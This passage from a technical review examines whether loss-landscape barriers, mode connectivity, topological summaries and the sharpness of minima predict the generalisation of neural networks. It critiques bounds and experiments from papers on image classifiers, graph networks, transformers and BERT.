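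All three results may arise because barriers appear when a network has little capacity to spare for fitting its training set. Narrowing the network reduces its capacity. Memorising wrong labels uses capacity, and so does fitting extra correct examples. Narrow networks and wrong labels raise test error, whereas extra correct examples lower it, so whether barriers go with higher or lower test error depends on why capacity is short. Yang and colleagues remark that larger datasets need larger models to keep the landscape connected, which fits this explanation, but they do not test the explanation directly.

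### When training to zero loss does harm

Yang and colleagues found a case where training until the training loss is almost zero, as practitioners in image recognition often do, lowers test accuracy. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, fixed the network width at a value where barriers were high, and varied the batch size. With large batches, the networks reached almost zero training loss and ended in flat regions. Small batches made training noisier, which kept the training loss more than ten times as high and led to sharp minima, but these runs had the best test accuracy at that width. Varying the learning rate instead of the batch size gave almost identical results.

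They saw something similar when they trained transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to translate German into English using 4,000 sentence pairs. Barriers remained even when each word was represented by 512 numbers, the largest size they tried, and models with zero training loss could generalise quite poorly.

From this they derive a rule based on the connectivity (mc) measured after training with little noise. If mc is near zero, training to zero loss is safe, but if it is strongly negative, stopping earlier may be better.

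The image result holds only for a constant learning rate. At a constant rate, large batches keep noise low throughout training, and Yang and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to insufficient exploration of the landscape. When they lowered the learning rate during training, accuracy improved most for networks close to the boundary between poor and good connectivity. They conjecture that noisy early training helps most where the landscape is nearly connected. In the shorter conference version of the paper, they state the zero-loss result without the learning-rate condition, which makes it look more general than it is.

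Memorisation could also explain the result without any effect from barriers. A narrow network that reaches zero loss has fitted the wrong labels too, and has little spare capacity to do so without disturbing its other predictions. Noisy training would help by keeping the network from fitting those labels. On this account, lack of capacity causes both the barriers and the damage to predictions. Barriers may still be a useful sign that further training has started to hurt, but held-out examples would show this with less computation.

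### A bound for graph networks

Yang and colleagues offer a pattern and a rough mechanism. A theorem bounding the generalisation gap in terms of the barrier would be much stronger, and Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Unveiling Mode Connectivity in Graph Neural Networks*. A graph neural network makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the research field of each paper in a citation network. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours.

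In graph networks trained on 12 graphs, the straight line between two solutions often crossed a high barrier, but in most cases a curve with one bend avoided it. The barrier's height depended much more on the graph than on the type of network. In simulated graphs with two classes, barriers were lower when there were more links and when the features separated the classes better. They were also lower when nodes linked mainly within their own class or mainly to the other class than when their links were more mixed. Many of these properties also make the classes easier to predict, so a correlation between barriers and accuracy across graphs would not be surprising.

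Their bound on the generalisation gap, here the test loss minus the training loss, is

gap ≤ O( 8B · n^(3/2) / (m(n − m)) · log(c(T)) · T^ρ · log(1/δ) )

B is the barrier between two networks trained for T steps from different starting weights. The graph has n nodes, of which m have labels, and the bound should hold with probability at least 1 − δ. These are the only stated assumptions, with no conditions on the architecture, the loss or the learning rate. Li and colleagues do not define ρ or c(T), or say whether B is measured along the straight line or the curve. They refer to a proof in an appendix, but the appendix does not contain it. Their two losses are sums over nodes instead of averages, so a graph with 900 test nodes and 100 training nodes would have a large gap between them even if the network did equally well on both sets of nodes.

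The O hides an unknown constant, so we can't calculate an actual limit from the formula. For a rough estimate, we can assume that this constant and log(c(T)) both equal 1, ρ is ½, and the losses are averages. With 1,000 nodes, 100 of them labelled, 200 training steps, a δ of 0.05 and a barrier of 0.1, the bound then allows a gap of about 12. Random guessing among ten classes has an average cross-entropy of 2.3, so a limit of 12 rules out practically nothing. The bound falls below 2.3 only if the barrier is below about 0.02. Other values of ρ would change these figures a great deal.

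A more serious problem is that when the barrier is zero, the bound implies that the test loss cannot exceed the training loss. Consider a graph network with a single layer of weights, followed only by the step that turns scores into probabilities. Its cross-entropy is convex, so on the straight line between any two weight settings, the loss never rises above the weighted average of the losses at the ends. Li and colleagues define the barrier as the largest rise above that average, so along the straight line it is zero for every pair of such networks. If the theorem were true, these networks could never overfit, but they can, like any other classifier with enough features and few labels. A correct bound would need either an assumption that excludes this case or an extra term that remains when the barrier is zero.

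The theorem therefore does not support the view, so the evidence for it has to come from measurements. Li and colleagues report that the generalisation gap correlates more strongly with the barrier than with validation accuracy, which is accuracy on a held-out set used to choose between models. They suggest using the barrier to choose which saved version of a network to keep. They measure the barrier as a drop in training accuracy along the path, not as the rise in loss used in the theorem.

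Validation accuracy is a weak baseline for predicting the gap because it estimates test accuracy. A network can have low test accuracy and a small gap, like the first of the three CIFAR-10 classifiers in the opening section. For the same reason, a small gap is not a good basis for choosing a network. The natural estimate of the gap is training accuracy minus validation accuracy, which requires no extra computation, but Li and colleagues do not report how the barrier compares with it.

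### Saddles and persistence in slices of the landscape

Another approach starts from a single trained network and maps the loss around it. Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective*, pick two directions in weight space, either at random or along the two steepest directions of the Hessian. They compute the loss on a grid of points in that plane and build a merge tree of its pools. They then count the saddles and average the persistence, which is bar length measured inside this two-dimensional slice. (The lead author is Tiankai Xie, not the Xie of the escape-time formula in the previous section.)

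Their first test compares four ResNet-20 image classifiers that have shortcuts past their layers with four that don't, all on CIFAR-10. The networks with shortcuts averaged 92% accuracy, and the others averaged 90%. Removing the shortcuts increased the number of saddles and lowered the average persistence.

The second test uses physics-informed neural networks, whose training loss measures how badly the output violates an equation. Xie and colleagues trained them on waves moving at constant speeds from 1 to 10, using a single random seed. At speeds of about 7 and above, the networks failed to reproduce the wave. The number of saddles and the average persistence both rose with the error.

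Higher persistence goes with better accuracy in the image classifiers but with larger error in the physics networks. Averaging the bar lengths may explain the reversal. If a slice has one bar of length 1, the average is 1. Adding nine small bumps of 0.05 each would lower the average to 0.145, although the slice would be more rugged. The saddle count behaves consistently across the two tests, but the image result compares only two architectures, and the physics result concerns failed training more than generalisation, because those networks never fitted the equation.

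Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LossLens*, combine such slices with Yang and colleagues' measurements in an interactive display. They examined the same kinds of ResNet-20 and found better connectivity with shortcuts than without. (The text describes the merge tree with shortcuts as less branched, which agrees with the earlier paper, but one caption describes it as more branched.) They also trained 200 physics networks, half with a wave speed of 1 and half with a speed of 50. The faster wave led to larger errors, worse connectivity and more branches. Finally, they trained three vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and three on the same number of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The second group had higher test accuracy, better connectivity and, in the slices they compared, fewer branches.

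All of this agrees with the view, but the evidence comes from analysts reading a display, without correlation coefficients. Some of it also conflicts with the account of Yang and colleagues, who had never seen a landscape where trained networks gave similar outputs but were poorly connected. The vision transformers trained on ordinary images gave more similar outputs than the other group, yet were separated by barriers. They were also less accurate, although similarity was the measure that best tracked accuracy when Yang and colleagues varied the amount of data.

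### A single score for roughness

Chen and colleagues reduce the merge tree to one number, the saddle–minimum average distance (SMAD):

SMAD = (1/k) Σᵢ (pᵢ / R) · (wᵢ / N)

The slice has k minima. For the i-th minimum, pᵢ is the height from the minimum to the first saddle above it, and wᵢ is the number of grid points in its basin. Each pᵢ is therefore a basin depth, not a bar length. R is the range of losses in the slice, and N is the total number of grid points. Chen and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign of a smooth landscape with shallow, connected basins.

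The formula does not always behave that way. A slice with two basins of equal size, each with a depth of 0.4 as a share of R, scores ½ × (0.4 × ½ + 0.4 × ½) = 0.2. A slice with twenty equal basins of the same depth scores 0.02. The second slice has ten times as many basins and equally high barriers, but it counts as ten times smoother because the formula divides by the number of basins twice, once in the average and once through their sizes.

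The experimental results are mixed. Adding shortcuts to ResNet-20 lowered the mean score about fortyfold, from 0.0057 to 0.00015, but the standard deviation without shortcuts was 0.0098, larger than the mean. The three CIFAR-10 classifiers scored 0.234 (underfitted), 0.130 (well fitted) and 0.294 (overfitted). The best network had the lowest score, but the overfitted network had a higher score than the underfitted one even though its test accuracy was also higher. When Chen and colleagues compared two architectures on ten molecular properties, differences in SMAD did not correlate significantly with differences in accuracy.

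Their strongest result comes from six graph networks that predict the selectivity of chemical catalysts. The networks differed in input features and in how much artificially varied data they were trained on. Their order by SMAD almost matched their order by error on a separate set of laboratory experiments (Spearman correlation 0.928, p = 0.008). This is a harder test than ordinary generalisation because the data come from a new source.

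However, the networks' errors on ordinary test data from the scientific literature rank them nearly as well, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.90 based on the published figures. The landscapes were computed on the same test data, so SMAD still required collecting it.

Chen and colleagues argue that SMAD adds information. They predicted each network's laboratory error from the other five, and adding SMAD to the ordinary test error cut the typical mistake from 0.135 to 0.020. That comparison exaggerates SMAD's benefit, because nearly all of the 0.135 comes from one network, which was trained without artificially varied data. Its ordinary test error is 0.80, while the others range from 0.64 to 0.67. A straight line through those five predicts a laboratory error of about 0.89 for it, but the true value is 0.57. Guessing the average of the other five networks, without using the test error,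 gives a typical mistake of only 0.041. Using SMAD still cuts that by about half, which is interesting but rests on six networks.

### What a few directions leave out

A two-dimensional slice of the loss landscape through one network normally contains none of the other networks that training would find, so its saddles are weak evidence about the barriers between trained solutions. Many of its apparent minima are probably not minima of the full landscape, because a point can have higher loss on every side within the slice and still have lower loss in one of the hundreds of thousands of directions outside it.

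Slices can also exaggerate barriers, because the lowest route between two points may leave the slice, and any path confined to the slice must then climb higher. Chen and colleagues found this in their chemistry networks, where basins that were separate in a three-dimensional slice belonged to one valley in five dimensions. They call the barriers in the smaller slice artefacts, and there is no reason to think that five dimensions are enough to remove all such artefacts.

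Adding dimensions rapidly increases the computation required. A grid with 11 points per direction needs 121 loss evaluations in two dimensions and 161,051 in five. Chen and colleagues usually stop there and use the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. These directions show clearly how the loss rises around a network, but a low-loss path to another solution is more likely to start along one of the many nearly flat directions, which such a slice omits.

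## The view that the shape of a minimum matters more than the barriers around it

Many researchers think the shape of a minimum is a better guide to generalisation than the barriers around it, which are harder to examine. They have studied the loss at the minimum, the size of the low-loss region around it and, above all, how steeply the loss rises from it.

### How low the minimum lies

Training ends at different heights in different runs, so it is natural to check whether the lower runs generalise better. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, did this for networks with one hidden layer. They trained 1,000 networks of each of five sizes on images of handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, and computed the correlation between training loss and test loss. (Depth in this sense is simply the training loss, not basin depth.)

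| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of training and test loss | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With 25 hidden units, differences in training loss account for 58% of the variance in test loss. With 500 they account for 17%.

The correlation is probably lower for large networks because they end up at nearly the same training loss, which leaves little variation to predict from. If nothing else about the networks changed, shrinking the spread of training losses to 38% of its original size would lower the correlation from 0.76 to 0.41. Choromanska and colleagues support this explanation with the spherical spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. In a large spin glass, almost all minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible energy. They apply the model to neural networks by making several assumptions that they call "possibly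 unrealistic", such as that the inputs to different paths through the network are independent.

They conclude that looking for the lowest minimum is pointless in a large network and may lead to overfitting. Their correlations support only the first claim. All five are positive, so even with 500 hidden units, networks with lower training loss tended to have lower test loss.

In the spin-glass model, the barrier to the lowest minimum grows in proportion to the size of the system, so the highest barriers would surround a minimum that is hardly worth reaching. Real networks may behave differently. In *Barcodes as Summary of Loss Function Topology*, bars moved lower as networks became deeper and wider. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) compares three networks fitted to the same 100 points. The smallest, with 31 parameters, had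 much higher barriers than the other two and sometimes got stuck in a minimum that fitted the target badly. But a high training loss would have shown this failure to fit without any measurement of barriers.

### How much space surrounds it

A large network can fit its training set in many ways, most of them useless on new data, yet training rarely ends in a useless one. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) argue that this is because minima that generalise well lie in basins so much larger in volume than the others that training is almost certain to land in one.

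To compare the two kinds, they first had to produce bad minima. They did so by "poisoning" the loss with extra examples that the network should get wrong:

poisoned loss = (1 − β) × average of −log p over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and β sets the strength of the poison. A large enough network can bring both averages close to zero. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Huang and colleagues found bad minima near every point they tried along an ordinary SGD run. On the SVHN dataset of house numbers, a normally trained ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both labelled every training image correctly.

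They then defined a basin as the region around a minimum where the loss stays below 0.1, and measured the distance r from the minimum to its edge in 3,000 random directions. For a network with d weights, the volume is

V = ω_d × average of r^d

where ω_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. On SVHN, the basins of good minima were at least 10^10,000 times as large as those of bad ones.

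A modest difference in the width of two basins can produce a very large difference in their volume, because networks have so many weights. Huang and colleagues' ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 269,722 weights, so a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume.

The same arithmetic makes the estimate unreliable. A direction in which the basin is 1% wider than average adds more than 10^1,000 times as much to the estimate as an average one, so the result depends almost entirely on the widest of the 3,000 directions sampled. The true volume may depend on even wider directions that nobody sampled. The finding that the measured radii shrank as test accuracy fell is more reliable.

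A bigger gap in the argument is that it compares one good basin with one bad basin, while the outcome of a random search depends on the total volume of each kind. There are 10^10,000 ways to assign ten labels to 10,000 new images, and almost all of them are mostly wrong. If each of these had its own small basin, the bad basins together could take up as much space as the good one, but nobody knows whether they do.

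Huang and colleagues have two pieces of indirect evidence that training tends to end in the good basins. They trained one architecture with 13 optimisers, two of which use no gradients, and all 13 generalised far better than a linear model with about as many parameters as a ResNet. This suggests that the loss surface matters more than the optimiser. They also built a problem whose ideal solution is sharp, by placing two rings of points so close together that any boundary between them almost touches the data. SGD no longer found the circular boundary. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* describes a similar experiment with two circles, in which small networks kept 100% test accuracy at every gap tried, even though the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. Those gaps may not have been narrow enough to prevent training from finding a good boundary.

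Basin volume may explain why training avoids disastrous minima without explaining the differences between the minima it finds. The poisoned networks had to fit thousands of wrong answers, which ordinary training does not require, so their basins are weak evidence about differences such as the eight-point accuracy gap between the two learning-rate schedules in the barcode experiment. The volumes also cannot be used to determine barrier heights, because the loss could rise by any amount beyond the 0.1 cutoff.

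### Flat minima as short descriptions

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. This is closer to Huang and colleagues' basins than to the curvature at a single point, which many later researchers measured.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument for flatness is based on how much information it takes to describe a network. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, and the loss stays low as long as each weight falls in the right interval of width 0.25, there are eight intervals to choose from and each weight needs three bits. If the minimum is sharper and the intervals have to be 0.002 wide, there are 1,000 of them and each weight needs ten bits. A network with a million weights would then need ten million bits instead of three million. According to the principle of minimum description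 length, if two models fit the data equally well, the one with the shorter description is simpler and should generalise better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this idea to build a training algorithm that looks for weights that give a low error even when specified imprecisely.

Flatness alone does not guarantee a short description. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for each weight. Another weakness of the argument is that rescaling the weights can change the width of the intervals without changing the network's function. A later section examines this problem.

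### Large and small batches

The best-known evidence for the flat-minima hypothesis comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They wanted to know why networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, five times each, until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they let each weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), searched for the highest loss within that box, and computed

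sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the minimum) / (1 + loss at the minimum)

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
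| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch networks reached sharper minima and were less accurate in all six cases. Keskar and colleagues argue that small-batch training is noisy enough to escape sharp basins, while large-batch training gets stuck in them. Around the sharp minima, the loss rose quickly in only about 5% of directions.

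The effect varies more in size than in direction. The MNIST network became 167 times as sharp and lost 0.22 points of accuracy, whereas the shallow CIFAR-100 network became nine times as sharp and lost more than three points. Comparing different architectures is doubtful anyway, but without such comparisons each row only compares two training recipes, which is also the weakness of the barcode experiment. Keskar and colleagues also tried to improve large-batch training, for instance by randomly altering the training images. These remedies narrowed the accuracy gap, but the minima stayed relatively sharp, so accuracy could improve a good deal without a flat minimum.

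Large batches also mean fewer updates. On the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, one pass takes ten updates with the large batches and about 195 with the small ones. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the accuracy gap to this difference. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adjusting the number of updates can remove the gap completely. It also reports that, with a suitable learning rate, batches of up to 8,192 images caused no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Sharpness could still link the number of updates to accuracy, because a run with more updates has more chances to leave a sharp minimum. But the original experiment can't separate that explanation from others that involve the length of training.

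### The PAC-Bayes bound

A mathematical guarantee also connects sharpness with test loss. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average loss of a randomly chosen network. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, add random Gaussian noise ν with standard deviation σ to every weight of a trained network θ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

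E[ L_new(θ + ν) ] ≤ L(θ) + { E[ L(θ + ν) ] − L(θ) } + 4 √( (1/n) ( ‖θ‖² / (2σ²) + ln(2n/δ) ) )

L is the training loss, L_new is the expected loss on new data, E is the average over the noise, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The term in curly brackets is the expected sharpness, which is how much the noise raises the training loss on average. More noise increases this term but makes the square root smaller, so the guarantee is better for a flat minimum, where more noise can be added before the loss rises much.

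For a loss between 0 and 1, with n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and ‖θ‖² = 1,000, the last term is 0.41 if the network tolerates noise of σ = 1. It rises to 4 if the network tolerates only σ = 0.1, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The second case is more realistic, because a network with a million weights and this value of ‖θ‖² has weights of typical size 0.03, and noise of σ = 1 would almost certainly ruin its performance.

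The bound is only an upper limit, so a network with a poor guarantee may still generalise well. It also applies to noisy copies of the network, not to the network itself. And it depends on both the sharpness and the size of the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues stress this last point, and their experiments support it. Among their smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on correct ones, although networks trained on random labels cannot generalise. They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a varying number of wrongly labelled ones, and test error rose with the number of wrong labels. Sharpness tracked this rise poorly, while weight norms, alone or combined with sharpness, tracked it better. Even the combination did not explain why test error kept falling as they widened a digit classifier beyond 128 hidden units.

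### Tests on modern networks

Most of the early evidence came from small image networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, studied transformers and larger datasets. They measured adaptive sharpness, which allows for rescaling by letting large weights move further than small ones, and compared it with test error using the Kendall rank correlation. This correlation is 1 if sharper networks always have higher test error and −1 if they always have lower test error.

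Andriushchenko and colleagues first compared 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They then compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with varying settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest ImageNet error, and the sharper versions did consistently better on sketches and other unusual images. The researchers attribute this to the learning rate. A low rate preserves more of what CLIP learned in pretraining, which helps with unusual images, and it also leads to sharper minima.

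They also compared 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random seed, so the comparison addresses the narrowest version of the question, whether a measurement can rank networks trained the same way. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a set of tricky sentences where errors ranged from 45% to 95%. But those sentences come from a different source than the training data. On ordinary test data the 50 networks were almost equally accurate, so there was hardly any difference in generalisation error to predict.

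In a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Flatter networks clearly generalised better among ResNets trained with the same kinds of image augmentation, which was the paper's best result for the flat-minima hypothesis. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between flatness and generalisation dropped to 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers normalised the networks' output scores. Among the transformers it was as low as −0.68. In both architectures, sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, whether or not a high learning rate improved generalisation.

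They use a very simple model to explain why no single measure of sharpness works everywhere. The model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, and each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. A solution with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (1, 1, 1, 1) (2 against 4), but sharper in the worst case (2 against 1). Average-case sharpness is the better guide when the true rule depends on few inputs, and worst-case sharpness is better when it depends on many, so choosing the measure requires knowing something about the rule.

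*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* goes further and reports that better networks often have sharper minima. The experiments compared runs that started from the same weights and used the same data order but differed in regularisation. One of the regularisers was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that lowers the highest loss near the current weights. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten seeds. In both measures, a higher value means a sharper minimum, despite the name of the second.

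| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Altered images | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Altered images and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The largest differences here are hard to interpret because the networks had not fitted the training set equally well. Cross-entropy flattens out as it approaches zero, so a plain network with a training loss of 0.0001 looks flat wherever it is. The networks trained on altered images still misclassified 1% to 2% of the training set and must have had much higher losses. The comparison between plain training and SAM is fairer, since both fitted every image. SAM's minima were still two to three times as sharp, with test accuracy seven points higher, though the losses may also have differed. Nor did sharper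 minima always generalise better. Raising the SAM radius from 0.25 to 0.5 made the minimum sharper by the Fisher–Rao norm but cut test accuracy from 83.5% to 62.9%.

In the same paper, networks trained on partly random labels had much higher Fisher–Rao norms, 108 with 20% random labels compared with 0.03 without any. This supports the older view less than it seems to, because the norms were measured on the correct labels, and a network that has memorised wrong labels is not at a minimum on the correct ones. That may be why Yang and colleagues, in the experiment described in the previous section, found instead that wrong labels hardly changed the Hessian.

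BERT is tiny by current standards, and the 2026 work on larger language models mostly tests flatness as a training goal. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) is the first attempt to use SAM in the reinforcement learning stage of language-model training, and it reports benefits on reasoning problems. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines whether reducing sharpness during fine-tuning helps robot-control models follow unfamiliar instructions. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) finds, in smaller models, that SAM speeds up delayed generalisation when the mechanisms for it are already present.

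A method that lowers sharpness can improve a network even if sharpness is not a good predictor of generalisation. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this to weight decay, where penalising large weights often helps even though the size of the weights is not always a reliable way to rank networks. *TuneAhead* (2026) does use flatness for prediction, by adding random noise to a language model after a short trial run of fine-tuning. It reports that the average rise in loss separates datasets that lead to good generalisation from those that lead to overfitting. This ranks datasets, so it doesn't show that flatness can rank models trained on the same data. There still seems to be no test of that on many large models.

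### Curvature and barrier height

Sharpness and barrier height would be interchangeable if every basin were a quadratic bowl of the same width. In a bowl with curvature λ, a rim at horizontal distance r from the minimum is ½λr² high. Barrier height therefore increases with both the sharpness of the minimum and the width of the basin.

Real basins level off near a saddle, where the slope is zero, so a quadratic bowl overestimates the barrier's height. For example, if the loss along the way out is ½λx² − kx³, the barrier peaks at r = λ/(3k) and its height is λr²/6, a third of the ½λr² that the bowl formula gives.

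Himmelblau's function, a standard test problem for optimisers, shows how far the two quantities can diverge:

f(x, y) = (x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)²

Himmelblau's function has four minima, all with a value of exactly zero. *A Function-Centric Perspective* gives the largest Hessian eigenvalue at each. It is 82.3 at (3, 2) and 80.6 near (−2.81, 3.13), so these two minima are about equally sharp by the usual measure. But the lowest saddle next to the first, calculated from the function's formula, is at 13.3, while the lowest next to the second is at 67.7, about five times as high. The polynomials of Barannikov and colleagues are a more extreme case, with bars of different lengths at minima whose first five derivatives are identical. Di Carlo and colleagues found the opposite case, with large changes in curvature along paths that had no loss barrier.

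In a large network, sharpness and barrier height also concern different directions. Sharpness describes how quickly the loss rises in the steepest direction from a minimum, while barrier height depends on how far the loss must rise along the easiest path to another minimum.

Measuring the loss further from the minimum might bring sharpness closer to barrier height, and Cheng and colleagues found that it often improves predictions. They took every pair of networks in which one was both flatter and simpler than the other, and counted how often that one had the larger generalisation gap. If the measures of sharpness and complexity were useless, this would happen in about half the pairs. For a ResNet-18 without normalisation layers, with weight size as the measure of complexity, it happened in 49.5% of pairs when sharpness was measured as curvature at the minimum. It happened in only 3.4% when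 sharpness was measured as the average rise in loss under noise of about half the size of each weight. For a similar VGG network, the figures were 61.0% and 3.0%.

Part of this improvement depends on the complexity measure. When Cheng and colleagues measured complexity from the network's outputs, curvature was wrong in only 4.1% of pairs for the ResNet, and the larger noise reduced this to 1.5%. For one wide ResNet without normalisation layers, even the larger noise left about 31% wrong. The networks also differed in their training settings, so the results do not show whether sharpness can rank networks trained with the same settings.

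The loss at a distance from a minimum is also different from the height of a barrier. Random noise samples all directions, while the barrier depends only on the path between minima with the lowest peak loss. A minimum in a steep-sided canyon with an open end would look sharp at any distance but have no barrier.

None of the work described so far compares bar length and sharpness on the same networks. Barannikov and colleagues report no curvatures for their CIFAR-10 networks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues measured no barriers. Yang and colleagues come closest, having measured both the Hessian and barriers. Barriers were sometimes the better guide, but only to differences between set-ups. To compare bar length and sharpness as predictors for individual networks, one could train a few dozen networks with a single recipe, measure both properties of each, and see which better predicts the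 ranking of their test errors.

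## The view that barriers between good solutions are mostly absent or artefacts of measurement

Barrier height can help predict generalisation error only if it varies between networks. Since 2018, several groups have reported that good solutions of large networks have almost no barriers between them, and that many of the barriers other researchers find are artefacts of how they were measured. If these groups are right, two such networks can both have barrier heights near zero and still have very different test errors.

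### Curved paths between image classifiers

Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each of 14 architectures on CIFAR-10, and again on CIFAR-100. The ten networks started from different random weights and ended up different, since no two ResNets or DenseNets (a related design with more shortcuts) shared more than 70% of their test mistakes.

Draxler and colleagues connected two networks by adapting a method that chemists use to study how molecules rearrange. The method moves a chain of points towards lower loss, perpendicular to the chain. The 2020 search by Barannikov and colleagues works in much the same way.

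A search like this can end on a path that is higher than necessary. Draxler and colleagues therefore connected one network to the other nine, removed the worst connection, and looked for a lower one between a different pair of networks. They repeated this until the remaining saddles were all of similar height. The table gives averages for four of the architectures.

| Data | Network | Training loss at the minima | Training loss at the saddle | Test error at the minima | Highest test error on the path |
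|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One convolutional layer, 12 channels | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | One convolutional layer, 12 channels | 1.617 | 1.903 | 51.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 33.3% | 34.7% |
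| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so most of these saddles are very low by comparison. During training, a DenseNet-100 on CIFAR-10 gets below its saddle loss only after about 205 of 266 passes through the data. Draxler and colleagues conclude that the minima are best seen as points in one connected region of low loss. This conclusion fits CIFAR-10 better than CIFAR-100, where the loss at the ResNet-56 saddle is seven times the loss at the minima.

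Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, independently reached the same conclusion with a simpler search. They used angular and smooth curves with one movable bend, like those that Yang and colleagues and Barannikov and colleagues used later. Each step of the search computes the loss at a random position on the curve and moves the bend to lower it. They tested VGG-16 (a deep image network without shortcuts), a 158-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. On the straight line between two CIFAR-10 networks, the test error rose to 66% for the wide ResNet, 80% for the 158-layer ResNet and 90% for VGG-16, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Along the curves, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant.

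The curves are not unique. Garipov and colleagues trained two one-bend curves between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, and the bends ended up 29.6 apart, while the networks themselves were only 50 apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many trained networks at once (*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*).

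### Reruns and newer searches

*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bug in the training script for Garipov and colleagues' original experiments limited the search to networks that lie close together. If so, the published curves do not show that independently trained networks are connected. The bug could also affect the results of Yang and colleagues, and the revised paper of Barannikov and colleagues, if they ran the same code.

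Tian and colleagues also reran Draxler and colleagues' search four times with the original code and settings. The highest training loss on the path varied from 0.5 to 1.5, whereas Draxler and colleagues reported 0.032 for ResNet-20 in 2018. Part of the difference may arise because the original search replaced bad paths and the four separate runs did not. Di Carlo and colleagues had more success with the method on wide ResNets, where they found paths whose loss was often lower than at the ends.

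Tian and colleagues' own search supports the original conclusion better than the original searches do. It walks from one network towards the other, a layer at a time:

1. Move the weights of one layer a small distance towards the target network.
2. Rescale them so that their variance returns to its starting value, because averaging two unrelated sets of weights shrinks it.
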